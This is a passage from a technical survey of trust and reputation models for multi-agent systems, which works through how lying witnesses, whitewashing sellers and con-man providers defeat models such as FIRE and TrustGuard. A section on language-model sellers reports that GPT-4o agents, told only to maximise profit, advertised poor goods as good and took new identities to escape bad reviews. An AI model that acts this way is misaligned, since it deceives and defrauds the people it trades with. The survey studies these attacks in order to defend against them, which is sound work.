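- *Certified reputation* comes from references. After each job B asks the customer for a signed rating, keeps the best ones, and shows them to any agent that is thinking of hiring it.

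### Weighing and merging the evidence

A rating in FIRE runs from −1 to +1 and covers one aspect of one job, such as quality or honesty. Each source *K* produces a trust value, which is the average of its ratings $v_i$ weighted by how recent they are:

$$T_K=\frac{\sum_i \omega_i v_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i=e^{-\Delta t_i/\lambda}$$

Here $\Delta t_i$ is the age of the rating. Huynh and colleagues set λ so that a rating loses half its weight in five rounds of their simulation. A rule has a fixed strength instead of an age.

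FIRE also computes the reliability of each trust value:

$$\rho_K=\left(1-e^{-\gamma\sum_i\omega_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\omega_i|v_i-T_K|}{\sum_i\omega_i}\right)$$

The left-hand factor grows with the amount of recent evidence. At the default γ of 0.69, one new rating gives 0.5 and two give 0.75. The right-hand factor falls as the ratings disagree. The overall estimate is then

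$$T=\frac{\sum_K W_K\,\rho_K\,T_K}{\sum_K W_K\,\rho_K}$$

where the coefficients $W_K$ are 2 for A's own experience, 2 for rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. References get the least weight because B chooses which ones to show. A source with no evidence has a reliability of 0 and drops out.

The rules could help a dishonest member of A's own team. One of Huynh and colleagues' examples has an agent expect complete honesty from any team-mate, at full strength. A rule at that strength weighs as much as one fresh experience, and its weight does not decrease over time.

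To apply FIRE to A and B, let a success rate of 0.8 correspond to a rating of 0.6, so that A's bar of 0.7 becomes 0.4. Suppose each witness sends one recent rating. W1, W2 and W3 send 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and L sends −0.6. The average is 0.3, so A would turn B down. But if B also shows ten recent references of 0.8, the witnesses' average has a reliability of 0.73 and the references' average has a reliability of almost 1. The overall estimate is then 0.50, equivalent to a success rate of 0.75, and A hires B.

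### How L loses its credibility

In that first version of FIRE, Huynh and colleagues assumed that all agents report honestly, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, dropped the assumption. Their idea is to treat reporting as a service like any other, so that A rates each witness for it. If A rates its own job with B at $v_a$ and a witness had rated B at $v_k$, the witness receives

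$$v_w=\begin{cases}1-|v_k-v_a| & \text{if } |v_k-v_a|<\iota\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tolerance threshold ι, 0.5 in most of the experiments, allows for honest disagreement. The witness's credibility is the average of these marks, again weighted by how recent they are. Agent A multiplies the weight of the witness's ratings by the witness's credibility, and ignores the ratings if the credibility is zero or below. A witness that A has never checked has a credibility of 0.5.

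Suppose A rates B's job at 0.6.

| Witness | Rating of B | Distance from A's rating | New credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| W2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| W3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| L | −0.6 | 1.2 | −1 (ignored) |

Without L, the witnesses' average rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which matches B's true rate. One exposed lie is enough to exclude L's reports, whereas in Yu and Singh's model L would keep 70% of its weight. The references also matter here, because they led A to hire B and discover that L had lied.

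But L can recover quickly. If it sends accurate ratings of other providers in each of the next two rounds, its credibility returns to 0.42, close to a stranger's. Providers that cheat in cycles exploit the same quick recovery, as the next section describes. L can also keep its lies inside the tolerance. If it rates B at 0.15, it is off by 0.45 and gets a credibility of 0.55, higher than a stranger's. That lie alone would not keep B from getting the job. But if A had not yet checked any of the witnesses and two accomplices told the same lie as L, the witnesses' average would fall to 0.375, below A's bar.

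The tolerance is also suitable only if a provider's quality varies little from job to job. If every job were a success (+1) or a failure (−1), two honest ratings of B could differ by 2. Suppose W1 and L each send ten ratings, W1 with eight successes and L with two. If A's first job with B goes well, W1's credibility is 0.6 and L's is −0.6. If it goes badly, which happens in one job in five, the two values swap, and A ignores W1 and believes L.

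Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), therefore lets A set the threshold itself. For each provider it has dealt with at least twice, A measures how much the service has varied, and it uses the average across providers as the threshold. Huynh tested this with equal numbers of honest and lying referees (the agents that sign references), making the providers more erratic in steps. Of the fixed thresholds, 0.5 classified ratings best while providers were steady, and 1.0 was best once they were erratic. The self-adjusting threshold matched or beat both throughout.

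### What each source added in a simulated market

Huynh and colleagues tested the original model, with honest witnesses, in a market of 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable. Five hundred consumers used each trust model. A job was worth between −10 and +10 to the consumer, and quality fell with distance from the provider, so two honest consumers could rate the same provider differently. Consumers usually chose the provider they trusted most, but sometimes tried one they had no information about. They did this less often as time went on.

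By the tenth job, consumers using FIRE gained 5.53 per job, against 3.62 for those using Sporas, the centralised system that favours recent ratings. FIRE did better even though, after ten rounds, it based each estimate on about 3 ratings, while Sporas used about 16. Huynh and colleagues attribute FIRE's lead to the extra weight it gives a consumer's own experience, which already reflects the consumer's distance from the provider.

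They then switched components on and off. Adding witnesses to direct experience raised the gain and made consumers learn faster, and so did adding references. When the consumers already had witnesses, references still made a large difference in the early jobs:

| Average gain per job | Job 1 | Job 3 | Job 5 | Job 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience and witnesses | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
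| The same, plus references | 0.71 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

The experiment with references also ran about 15 times faster than the one with witnesses, because consumers did not have to search for them. Huynh and colleagues did not test role-based rules, which depend too much on the application.

To imitate an open system, the FIRE experiments replaced up to 2% of the providers or up to 5% of the consumers in each round. In other runs, providers changed their quality or agents moved. Consumers using FIRE still gained around 6 per job in most runs with changes among the providers, and around 4 when providers abruptly switched type. With all these kinds of change at once, they gained between 4 and 5, while consumers using Sporas did no better than those choosing at random.

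*A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (2024) compared FIRE with CA, a model in which the asking agent does not choose the provider. FIRE coped better when providers came and went, but CA did better when consumers did, because consumers who leave can no longer share their opinions as witnesses. When that happens, FIRE must depend mainly on references, according to *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

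### When witnesses and referees lie

Huynh and colleagues tested the credibility rule in much the same market. They increased the share of lying witnesses from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. The liars inflated every rating in some runs and deflated every rating in others. Half of the liars shifted ratings by 0.3 to 1.0 on the scale from −1 to +1, and the rest by 1.0 to 2.0. Consumers used their own experience and witnesses' ratings, but not references.

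These consumers always gained more than those using Sporas, and far more than those choosing at random, who lost about 1 per job. Huynh's thesis reports that their gain stayed comparable to that in an honest market as long as fewer than half the witnesses lied. Even when every witness inflated its ratings, consumers eventually learned to ignore them all and rely on their own experience. Before that, they did badly for a while, because they found that the good providers fell short of the inflated reports and so tried the ordinary and bad ones, whose reports now looked better. The rule also worked when liars lied only 25% or 75% of the time.

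The runs with deflated ratings are a weak test of slander like L's. The liars underrated every provider by similar amounts, so the good ones still ranked highest, and even Sporas, which has no defence against lies, did fairly well. L lies about B to make others look better by comparison, which changes the ranking.

To test references, Huynh gave each consumer up to four friends among the providers. Some dishonest referees inflated their friends' references, and others also gave everyone else worse references. Consumers that used references with the credibility rule did better than Sporas users in every setting but one. In that setting, all referees lied grossly in both directions, so consumers rejected every reference and had only their own experience left. Small lies were harder to handle than gross ones because more of them fell within the tolerance.

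Another experiment let consumers learn how far to trust witnesses and references. Huynh made all witnesses lie while all references were honest, then swapped which group lied every 60 rounds. The learned coefficients followed the changes, and these consumers outperformed those with fixed coefficients in most of their jobs. The coefficient for references fell only gradually after referees began to lie, because providers were still showing honest references from earlier.

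### What a signed reference proves

A signature proves where a reference came from, but not that it is true or typical. Nobody can slander B through this channel, because if L signs a rating of −0.6, B leaves it out and A never learns that it exists.

Bad providers can also choose which references to show. Suppose provider C does well half the time, for an average rating of 0, and shows ten references of 0.8 from its better days. Using only these references, A would estimate C's success rate at 90% and hire it. If four honest witnesses each rate C at 0, the overall estimate falls to 0.28, equivalent to a success rate of 64%, and A turns C down. A therefore needs witnesses to learn what C has left out, but using them lets L influence A's estimates again.

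C's friends can also sign good references for jobs that went badly, or for jobs that never took place. A finds out only by hiring C, and then ignores those referees. But an unknown referee starts with a credibility of 0.5, so C could invent customers and replace them whenever A stops believing them. In Huynh's thesis, A can lower that starting value when most referees it has checked turn out to be unreliable. A then gives less weight to references from invented customers, but also to those from honest strangers.

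References are easier to obtain than witness reports. In a companion paper, *Certified reputation*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) point out that witness reports depend on self-interested agents being willing to share their experience. A referee has to give its rating only once per job, and a contract could require it. But the referee must give the rating to the agent it is judging. Huynh notes that this agent might retaliate for a bad reference or serve a customer better in the hope of a good one, and leaves the effects to future work.

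References do not help a new provider that has no past customers. In *FIRE*, the conference paper that first presented the model, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt promised a trust value in "virtually all circumstances", but in the journal article they wrote "most circumstances". They suggest that a newcomer join a scheme that vouches for its members and that A's rules can recognise, such as a manufacturer's list of authorised dealers.

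Huynh also proposes letting A question the references it receives, for instance by asking for more recent ones or ones from larger jobs. That would make it harder for C to rely on a few good days, although C would still choose what to send. A public record of feedback, such as the on-chain registry for AI agents discussed later, takes that choice away from the provider but gives L a place to publish its slander.

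## Experiments that set out to defeat the models

Until about 2009, most designers tested their models against easy opponents, whose past behaviour shows what they will do next. Examples are a provider that fails one job in five at random and a liar that distorts every rating by the same formula. Since 2009, several groups have tried to defeat the models, first with providers that choose when to cheat and later with witnesses that choose when to lie.

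### Sellers that time their cheating

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random in half of their sales, and a third followed a planned cheating tactic. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether the seller had shipped the goods. An honest sale earned the seller 25% of the price, while a seller that shipped nothing kept all of it, so one fraud paid as much as four honest sales. Every buyer reported honestly to every other buyer, which was the most favourable condition for the trust models being tested.

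The attacks targeted five systems. Three were the beta reputation system (without its filter), TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh's model. In the fourth, by Tran and Cohen, each buyer learns only from its own purchases. The fifth, Kerr and Cohen's own Basic Trunits, makes a seller deposit units of trust for every sale. A seller that cheats forfeits the deposit, and it cannot trade once its units run out.

The table gives the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's over the last 500 days. A value above 100 means that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

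| Tactic | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| All except proliferation | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

The reputation-lag tactic exploits the delay before bad feedback arrives. The seller trades honestly for 45 days, cheats every customer for the next 15, then abandons the account and opens a new one. If its sales stay level, 60 days of this bring in 75% more profit than 60 honest days. Against Yu and Singh's model, the attackers sold as much as honest sellers did, and judging by their profit, more than half of those sales, by value, were fraudulent. Against the beta system and TRAVOS, the tactic worked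 only once, because by the time the attackers came back under new names, buyers already knew reliable sellers and preferred them to strangers.

In the value-imbalance tactic, a seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones. TRAVOS did much worse than the beta system against this tactic. Kerr and Cohen attribute this to TRAVOS's caution about new witnesses and its reliance on the buyer's own experience, both of which made buyers slow to act on honest warnings that a seller had started to cheat.

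Re-entry is plain whitewashing, in which the seller always cheats and keeps changing accounts. These sellers also advertised every product, including ones they could not make. A buyer choosing at random among nine fraudulent offers and one honest one has a 90% chance of losing its money and only a 10% chance of finding a seller to go back to. Proliferation also floods the market with offers, but without cheating. A seller that lists its goods under many accounts is picked more often when buyers choose at random between equally rated sellers.

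For the last row, each attacker ran several tactics at once from separate accounts. It did not need to know which system it faced, because the accounts whose tactics failed sat idle while the others made money.

These results show that a system can fail, but not how often it would fail. Two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, and honest sellers regularly left the market while dishonest ones stayed. Kerr and Cohen also didn't tune the attackers' settings, so a tactic that failed here might succeed with better settings. No witness lied in any of the runs, so an insider like L would have made the results worse.

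### How many good deals pay for one cheat

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White used proofs to study a provider that alternates between good service and cheating. Their con-man builds trust up to a target level, cheats once, gives good service until trust returns to that level, and cheats again. If the number of good deals needed to regain the target after each cheat never rises above some limit, the con-man can repeat this cycle forever.

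In the beta system and TRAVOS, a provider with a target score of *T* needs *T*/(1 − *T*) good deals to return to it after each cheat, however many times it has cheated before. For a target of 0.8, that is four good deals. Three good deals take a new provider to 4/5, or 0.8. A cheat lowers its score to 4/6, and four good deals raise it to 8/10. The next cheat lowers it to 8/11, and four more good deals raise it to 12/15.

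The Yu and Singh rule they studied is an early one, from 2000, for an agent's own dealings. Trust runs from −1 to 1. Each good deal closes a fixed share α of the gap between current trust and 1, and each cheat widens that gap through a penalty β. The price of a cheat is

$$\theta = \frac{\ln(1-\beta)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an agent needs 2.1 good deals to regain the trust it loses by cheating once. A cheat lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.75, and the next three good deals raise it to 0.775, 0.798 and 0.818. Harsher settings increase the number needed, to 17 at α = 0.025 and β = 0.35, but it still doesn't grow from one cheat to the next.

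FIRE gives old ratings less weight, which helps the con-man. At the default setting, cheating once lowers his trust from 0.8 to 0.57, and six good deals restore it. In Regret, an older model whose direct-trust component FIRE adapted, fewer than nine good deals are enough.

Salehi-Abari and White rate the risk as high for Regret and the probabilistic models, where the con-man can succeed without knowing the model's settings, and as medium for FIRE and Yu and Singh's rule, where it must know them. FIRE's rating is doubtful, because the introduction to their longer report, *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, puts it with the high-risk models, and their formula supports that. For a target of 0.8, nine good deals are enough whatever FIRE's forgetting rate, so a con-man that doesn't know the rate can do nine.

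The victim's loss depends on the stakes. A provider that cheats on one job in five succeeds as often as B, so a score of 0.8 correctly describes its average. But B fails by accident, whereas the con-man can wait for the most expensive job to cheat.

The con-man also needs customers while it recovers. The victim in the simulations kept dealing with it, but A would not hire a provider whose trust is below its bar, which is 0.4 on FIRE's scale. The con-man therefore has to build enough trust before cheating to stay above the bar afterwards. Under FIRE's default settings, trust of 0.61 is enough for one cheat, and four good jobs then restore it.

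### The model that resisted

AER, Salehi-Abari and White's own scheme, changes Yu and Singh's rule so that every cheat makes the next recovery harder. After each cheat the reward α shrinks and the penalty β grows:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha(1-\beta), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma(1-\beta)$$

With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 at the start, the formula for θ gives these prices for a con-man that always returns to its target:

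| Cheat | Reward α | Penalty β | Good deals needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.280 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.352 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.417 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.475 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.528 | 66 |

Salehi-Abari and White prove that a cheater needs more and more good deals to regain trust, so no fixed cycle of cheating and good deals can exploit AER forever. They also describe AER as forgiving, since enough good deals always restore trust.

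AER penalizes an agent like B much more heavily. Suppose B starts with trust of 0.8 and fails exactly every fifth job. Its trust after successive runs of four good jobs is 0.80, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.38, and the fifth failure takes it below zero. AER cannot distinguish an honest provider with a 20% failure rate from a con-man on a five-job cycle, but the con-man can escape its record by taking a new name.

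### TrustGuard's answer to oscillation

One design had already taken on such behaviour before these attacks appeared. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), proposed a trust value for peer-to-peer networks that combines a provider's latest ratings, its history, and any sudden change:

$$TV = w_R R + w_H H + w_D (R-H)$$

*R* is the average rating in the current period and *H* is a weighted average over a fixed number of past periods. The weight $w_D$ is larger when the provider is getting worse than when it is improving.

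In one setting, $w_R$ is 0.1, $w_H$ is 0.9, and $w_D$ is 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. A provider with a perfect history that cheats throughout one period drops from 1 to 0.7. A provider with a completely bad history that behaves perfectly for one period rises only from 0 to 0.15.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured the attacker's cost as the average amount by which its behaviour was better than its trust value. Good service that earned no credit raised this cost, and cheating on undeserved trust lowered it. Against attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods, the costs were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02 when the model remembered 5, 10 and 15 periods. When the model used a simple average, the cost was close to zero.

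An attacker that knows the length of the system's memory can exploit it by switching between good and bad behavior at exactly that interval, because the bad stretch is no longer in the record by the time the good one ends. To keep a long memory with little storage, TrustGuard stores averages over stretches that double in length, so eight numbers cover about 256 periods. An attacker can still outlast this, but it must behave well for much longer.

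TrustGuard also limits what a witness can report. Both parties sign a proof before each deal, and the system accepts a rating only with that proof, so L could not claim to have seen B do 1,000 jobs. Two accomplices can still invent deals with each other. To deal with them, an agent weights each witness by how closely their ratings of the same providers agree:

$$\text{Sim}(A,L) = 1-\sqrt{\text{mean squared difference between } A\text{'s and } L\text{'s ratings}}$$

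In simulations with 1,024 peers, weighting witnesses by similarity stayed accurate even when large groups of liars colluded. The usual method of weighting them by their reputation as providers failed with only a few colluders. But similarity weighting does not detect a witness who lies about only one provider. If witness L agrees with A about every provider both have used and lies only about B, its similarity to A is 1, the maximum.

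### Six attacks by lying witnesses

*Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) used a testbed to compare defences against witnesses that plan their lies. The paper is a shorter account of the experiments in Lizi Zhang's thesis. In the test market, one honest and one dishonest seller together handled half of all trade, and the lying witnesses tried to move business to the dishonest one. Twenty buyers each made one purchase a day for 100 days.

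In the constant attack, liars always gave dishonest sellers good ratings and honest sellers bad ones. In the camouflage attack, they rated the smaller sellers fairly at first. In the whitewashing attack, each liar opened a new account after every rating. These three attacks used six liars among 20 buyers. The other three attacks, which Zhang and colleagues call Sybil attacks, repeated them with 14 liars.

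The score is 1 if honest buyers always chose the honest large seller and −1 if they always chose the dishonest one. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

With liars in the minority, the constant and camouflage attacks did little harm. The majority filter scored 0.84 against the constant attack and 0.87 against camouflage, and TRAVOS scored 0.96 and 0.88. Zhang and Cohen's personalised approach scored about 1 against both, as did iCLUB, which groups witnesses by how similar their ratings are to the buyer's own. Whitewashing defeated only the majority filter, which scored −0.48.

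The defences did much worse when liars were in the majority. Against constant lying, the filter failed almost completely, scoring −0.98, and iCLUB averaged −0.09 with results that varied widely between runs. TRAVOS still scored 0.66 and the personalised approach 0.84. Camouflage by a majority defeated the filter (−0.63) and TRAVOS (−0.60), while the personalised approach scored 0.67 and iCLUB 0.95. All four failed against the last attack, a whitewashing majority. The filter scored −0.60, iCLUB −0.16, and both TRAVOS and the personalised approach −1.00.

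The filter's failure against whitewashing gets worse as honest buyers gain experience. Suppose after ten days each of the 14 honest buyers has given a good seller five good ratings, and liars have added 30 bad ones from single-use accounts. The pooled score is 0.70. An honest buyer's range starts at 0.46, below the pooled score, so the filter keeps all the ratings. After 40 days at the same rates there are 280 good ratings and 120 bad ones, and the score is still 0.70. But an honest buyer's range starts at 0.80, above the pooled score, so the filter discards the ratings of all 14. The range of an account with one bad rating runs from 0.005 to 0.90, so the filter keeps every false rating, and the good seller's score falls to 0.01.

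TRAVOS and the personalised approach fail for a different reason, which Zhang and colleagues call soft punishment. Suppose a buyer trusts each of 14 liars at 0.4 and each of six honest witnesses at 0.6, and each witness has given one rating. An honest seller then scores 0.41 and a dishonest one 0.59. The buyer trusts the liars less, but not by enough to make up for their number. With trust values of 0.1 and 0.9, the honest seller would score 0.73.

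This suggested ignoring every witness whose trust is below 0.5 and then applying a filter to the rest. The personalised approach followed by the majority filter scored at least 0.87 against all six attacks, and either discounting model followed by iCLUB scored at least 0.91. TRAVOS followed by the majority filter still failed against a camouflaged majority, scoring −0.57, because the liars had earned trust slightly above 0.5. Discounting after the majority filter did not help, because the filter had already removed honest ratings.

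The cutoff works by a narrow margin, because many of the liars it excluded had trust just below 0.5. It also depends on the initial trust a model assigns to new witnesses. The testbed started every witness at 0.5, but the original TRAVOS starts them at 0.2, so the same cutoff would also exclude every honest newcomer.

### The least a rating can tell

A testbed can only cover the attacks its designers think of. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, instead worked out the most harmful attack possible. They measured how much information a rating could give an ideal asking agent, whichever trust model it used.

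They assume that a provider is equally likely to have done a job well or badly, so the asking agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. An honest rating removes all of it and a useless rating removes none. If a witness is honest with probability *p*, and a dishonest witness tells the truth with probability *a*, a single rating is true with probability *x* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* and carries

$$I = 1 + x\log_2 x + (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

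bits. When A asks one of its four witnesses at random, *p* is 0.75. The worst L can do is always lie, which leaves 0.19 bits. If at most half the witnesses are honest, the liars can reduce the information to zero by telling the truth just often enough that half of all ratings are true.

How much an agent learns from a series of ratings by the same witness depends heavily on whether it can check the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call an agent that never can a blind user, and one that always can an aware user. A blind user can't use earlier ratings to judge later ones, so a dishonest witness that uses camouflage, telling the truth before it lies, only gives away true information. At *p* = 0.75, ten ratings carry 1.9 bits if a dishonest witness always lies, and 5.9 bits if it tells the truth in the first five.

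Camouflage is just as weak against an aware user. Once the user catches the first lie, it knows the witness will lie from then on, so it can reverse every later rating. Over the whole series, the user loses less than one bit of information, the same as if the witness had lied from the start.

The most harmful witness is unpredictable, because the user cannot reverse random ratings. It tells the truth slightly less than half the time at first, always lies at least once in the series, and rates at random after its first lie.

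| Ratings from one witness, *p* = 0.75 | Information under camouflage | Information under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 10 | 9.2 bits | 6.7 bits |

Attackers can make ratings worthless to an aware user only if they greatly outnumber the honest witnesses. When each witness gives *n* ratings, at most 1/2ⁿ of the witnesses can be honest, which is 1 in 32 for five ratings and 1 in 1,024 for ten. For two ratings the limit is 1 in 4, as if only one of A's four witnesses were honest. Each of the three liars would tell the truth in its first rating with probability 1/3. A liar that told the truth first would lie in its second rating, and one that lied first would then lie or tell the truth with equal probability. Whatever A learned about a witness's first rating, the second would still be equally likely to be true or false.

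An agent with imperfect hindsight is nearly as hard to deceive completely as one with perfect hindsight. Wang and colleagues prove for two ratings, and find numerically for five, that the threshold for complete deception is the same for any agent whose checks are better than guessing. They also find that the most harmful attacker never starts by telling the truth more than half the time.

Existing models use only part of the information in the ratings. In the 2012 testbed, a camouflaged majority defeated TRAVOS with an honest share of 0.3. By Wang and colleagues' formula, ten such ratings from one witness would still give an aware user 9.1 of a possible 10 bits. TRAVOS lost because it relies on witnesses behaving consistently and cannot reverse a lie.

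A is also not an aware user in the case that matters most, because if the slander succeeds, A never sees B's work. L needs to cause only one wrong decision, not to hide information in general, and a long honest record followed by one well-placed lie may do that better than random ratings.

### Letting a program look for the attack

In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems* (2019), Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman used a program to search for lies that would raise one provider's rank among 20. The program controlled two of 20 witnesses and could add a limited number of false observations, between 4 and 20 in the main tests. In each run, it sampled 1% of the possible attacks and kept the best one. The researchers repeated this 3,000 times for each setting.

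The targets were the beta system, TRAVOS, EigenTrust (which computes trust from the whole network of ratings), HABIT (a Bayesian successor to TRAVOS) and a plain average. The attacker gained at least two places on average against each. EigenTrust and TRAVOS were significantly more vulnerable than the others, and several systems did worse than the plain average.

The most effective attacks usually combined praise for the attacker with slander of its rivals. In an illustration with five providers, the attacker is third with a score of 0.62, behind rivals with 0.63 and 0.72. The attack uses five false observations: one in the attacker's favour, one against the second-place provider, and three against the leader. The attacker's score rises to 0.63, while the second-place provider falls to 0.59 and the leader to 0.62, which puts the attacker first. No single lie needs to be large, because the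 attacker only has to pass each rival by a little.

The program could see all the evidence and knew which system it was attacking, so these are close to worst cases for so few lies. Güneş and colleagues argue that designers should test against such an attacker, and suggest training detectors on the patterns the search finds.

### Language-model sellers

The sellers in Kerr and Cohen's market followed tactics that the experimenters had written. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would find the same weaknesses unprompted. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the sellers' only instruction was to maximise their profit. Sellers earned $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one labelled honestly and $6 on a poor one advertised as good.

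The experimenters also interviewed the sellers in every round and made them choose between an exploitative plan and an honest one. When told to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller chose to cheat. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. In 43% they would exploit buyers' early ignorance, and in 16% they would exploit delayed feedback.

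The answers are weak evidence of what sellers would do, because some questions described situations that had not happened. The re-entry question, for example, described every seller as having many bad reviews for past fraud. The sellers' conduct was milder than their answers, but still dishonest. In those runs, 26% of the units they listed were poor products advertised as good, and sellers took a new identity about once each. In a separate comparison, counterfeits made up 13% of sales.

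The experiment shows little about whether ratings deter such sellers. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated every time, but these sellers passed up most chances to cheat.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a stake, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake if the claim was false. Counterfeit sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, and buyers' total gain nearly doubled. The improvement almost disappeared when the experimenters told sellers that a price war had begun. Under that condition, sellers sold 8 counterfeits per run with stakes and 10 without.

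A stake protects a buyer without anyone's testimony, but only because the simulation compares each challenged product with its advertisement and never makes a mistake. Nobody can check a translation's quality that way, so a buyer of translations would still depend on witnesses and their reasons for telling the truth.

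## Peer prediction: paying witnesses to tell the truth

The trust models described so far try to estimate how much of each testimony to believe. Peer prediction instead gives witnesses a motive to be truthful, by paying for reports at rates that make an honest report earn more on average than a false one. The payment depends on how well one witness's report predicts another's, so nobody has to check B's work. Slander can therefore cost L money even on A's first day, and even if A turns B down.

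Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for reviews of products whose quality does not change. They thought it could extend to sellers, but warned that if a seller varied its service strategically, one customer's experience might no longer help predict the next customer's.

### From a report to a payment

A central service, the centre, collects the reports. To pay a witness, it takes three steps.

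1. It starts with a probability, which everyone shares, that B is a good provider.
2. It updates that probability with the witness's report and forecasts what another witness, the reference witness, will say.
3. It scores the forecast against what the reference witness does say. It uses a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its highest expected score for stating its true beliefs.

The witness only has to report what it saw. One proper scoring rule is the quadratic rule. If report *a* leads the centre to give answer *x* the probability *g*(*x* | *a*), and the reference witness answers *x*, the score is

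$$R(x \mid a) = 2\,g(x \mid a) - \sum_y g(y \mid a)^2$$

Suppose B is equally likely to be a good provider, which does 80% of its jobs well, or a bad one, which does 20% well. Each witness has seen one job. A good job raises the probability that B is good from 0.5 to 0.8, so the chance that the reference witness also saw a good job is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a bad job it is 0.32. The scores are then:

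| Witness reports | Reference witness says "good" | Reference witness says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.795 | 0.075 |
| "bad" | 0.075 | 0.795 |

If the reference witness is honest, a witness that saw a good job expects 0.68 × 0.795 + 0.32 × 0.075 = 0.565 for reporting it truthfully and 0.306 for lying. The same holds for a witness that saw a bad job. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because no witness gains by lying if the others are honest.

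In this symmetrical case the rule amounts to paying for agreement, but that would not work in general. In an example by Miller and colleagues, a high-quality product satisfies 85% of customers and a low-quality one 45%, with equal odds of each. A dissatisfied customer still thinks the next one is 54% likely to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to say "good". But a "good" report makes the centre forecast satisfaction at 71%, which is higher than her own estimate. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, she expects a score of −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. The centre can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing anyone's incentives.

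### Honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium

If all four witnesses always say "good", each earns 0.795 instead of 0.565, without looking at B's work. None gains by switching to "bad" alone, since that would earn 0.075. In this uninformative equilibrium, the reports agree perfectly but give A no information about B's work.

Miller and colleagues partly address this by charging each witness's payment to another witness that cannot influence it. The group as a whole then cannot profit from collusion. In the example, each witness both receives and pays out 0.795. But honest witnesses also break even on average, so they have no reason to prefer honesty to the uninformative equilibrium. A witness that knows its observations are less accurate than the others' expects to lose money and may refuse to take part.

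### What it costs to outbid L

L also wants B to lose the work, which gives it a reason to lie apart from the payments. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all payments until the loss from lying exceeds any such gain. Suppose L would gain $10. Lying lowers its expected payment by 0.259 points, so each point must be worth $38.58. If the centre also subtracts a constant so that disagreement pays nothing, agreement pays $27.78 and an honest witness expects $18.89. The centre doesn't know which witness is the insider, so it must offer all four the same terms, and preventing a $10 fraud costs about $76.

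This costs less when witnesses have more experience. If each has seen ten jobs, as in A's case, and reports only whether most of them went well, honest witnesses almost always agree. Paying $10.41 for agreement is then enough, and the total is about $40.

The centre must still guess how much L stands to gain by lying. If it guesses too low, L lies anyway, and the scheme does not discount the report. A then counts 26 good jobs out of 40, as it did without any defence, and turns B down.

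The payments also depend on B being largely unknown. If W1's report of (8, 2) is already public, one more job barely changes anyone's forecast, and even the cheapest payments that outweigh a $10 gain from lying average about $5,800 per honest report. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, note that lying also becomes less useful as reports accumulate, because a single report has little effect. They advise the centre to stop collecting feedback once it knows the provider well enough.

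### Brokers that buy and sell reputation

Jurca and Faltings built a simpler version for software agents in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (2003). They knew the scoring-rule approach from a working paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), but objected that it requires accurate knowledge of how agents behave. In their system, broker agents buy reports and sell reputation information. A broker pays for a report about an agent only if it matches the next report about that agent.

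Before each deal, B signs two updated versions of its record, one with an extra good report and one with an extra bad one, and its partner chooses which one to file. L cannot report on B without having dealt with it, and B cannot suppress a bad report, as it could with the references in FIRE.

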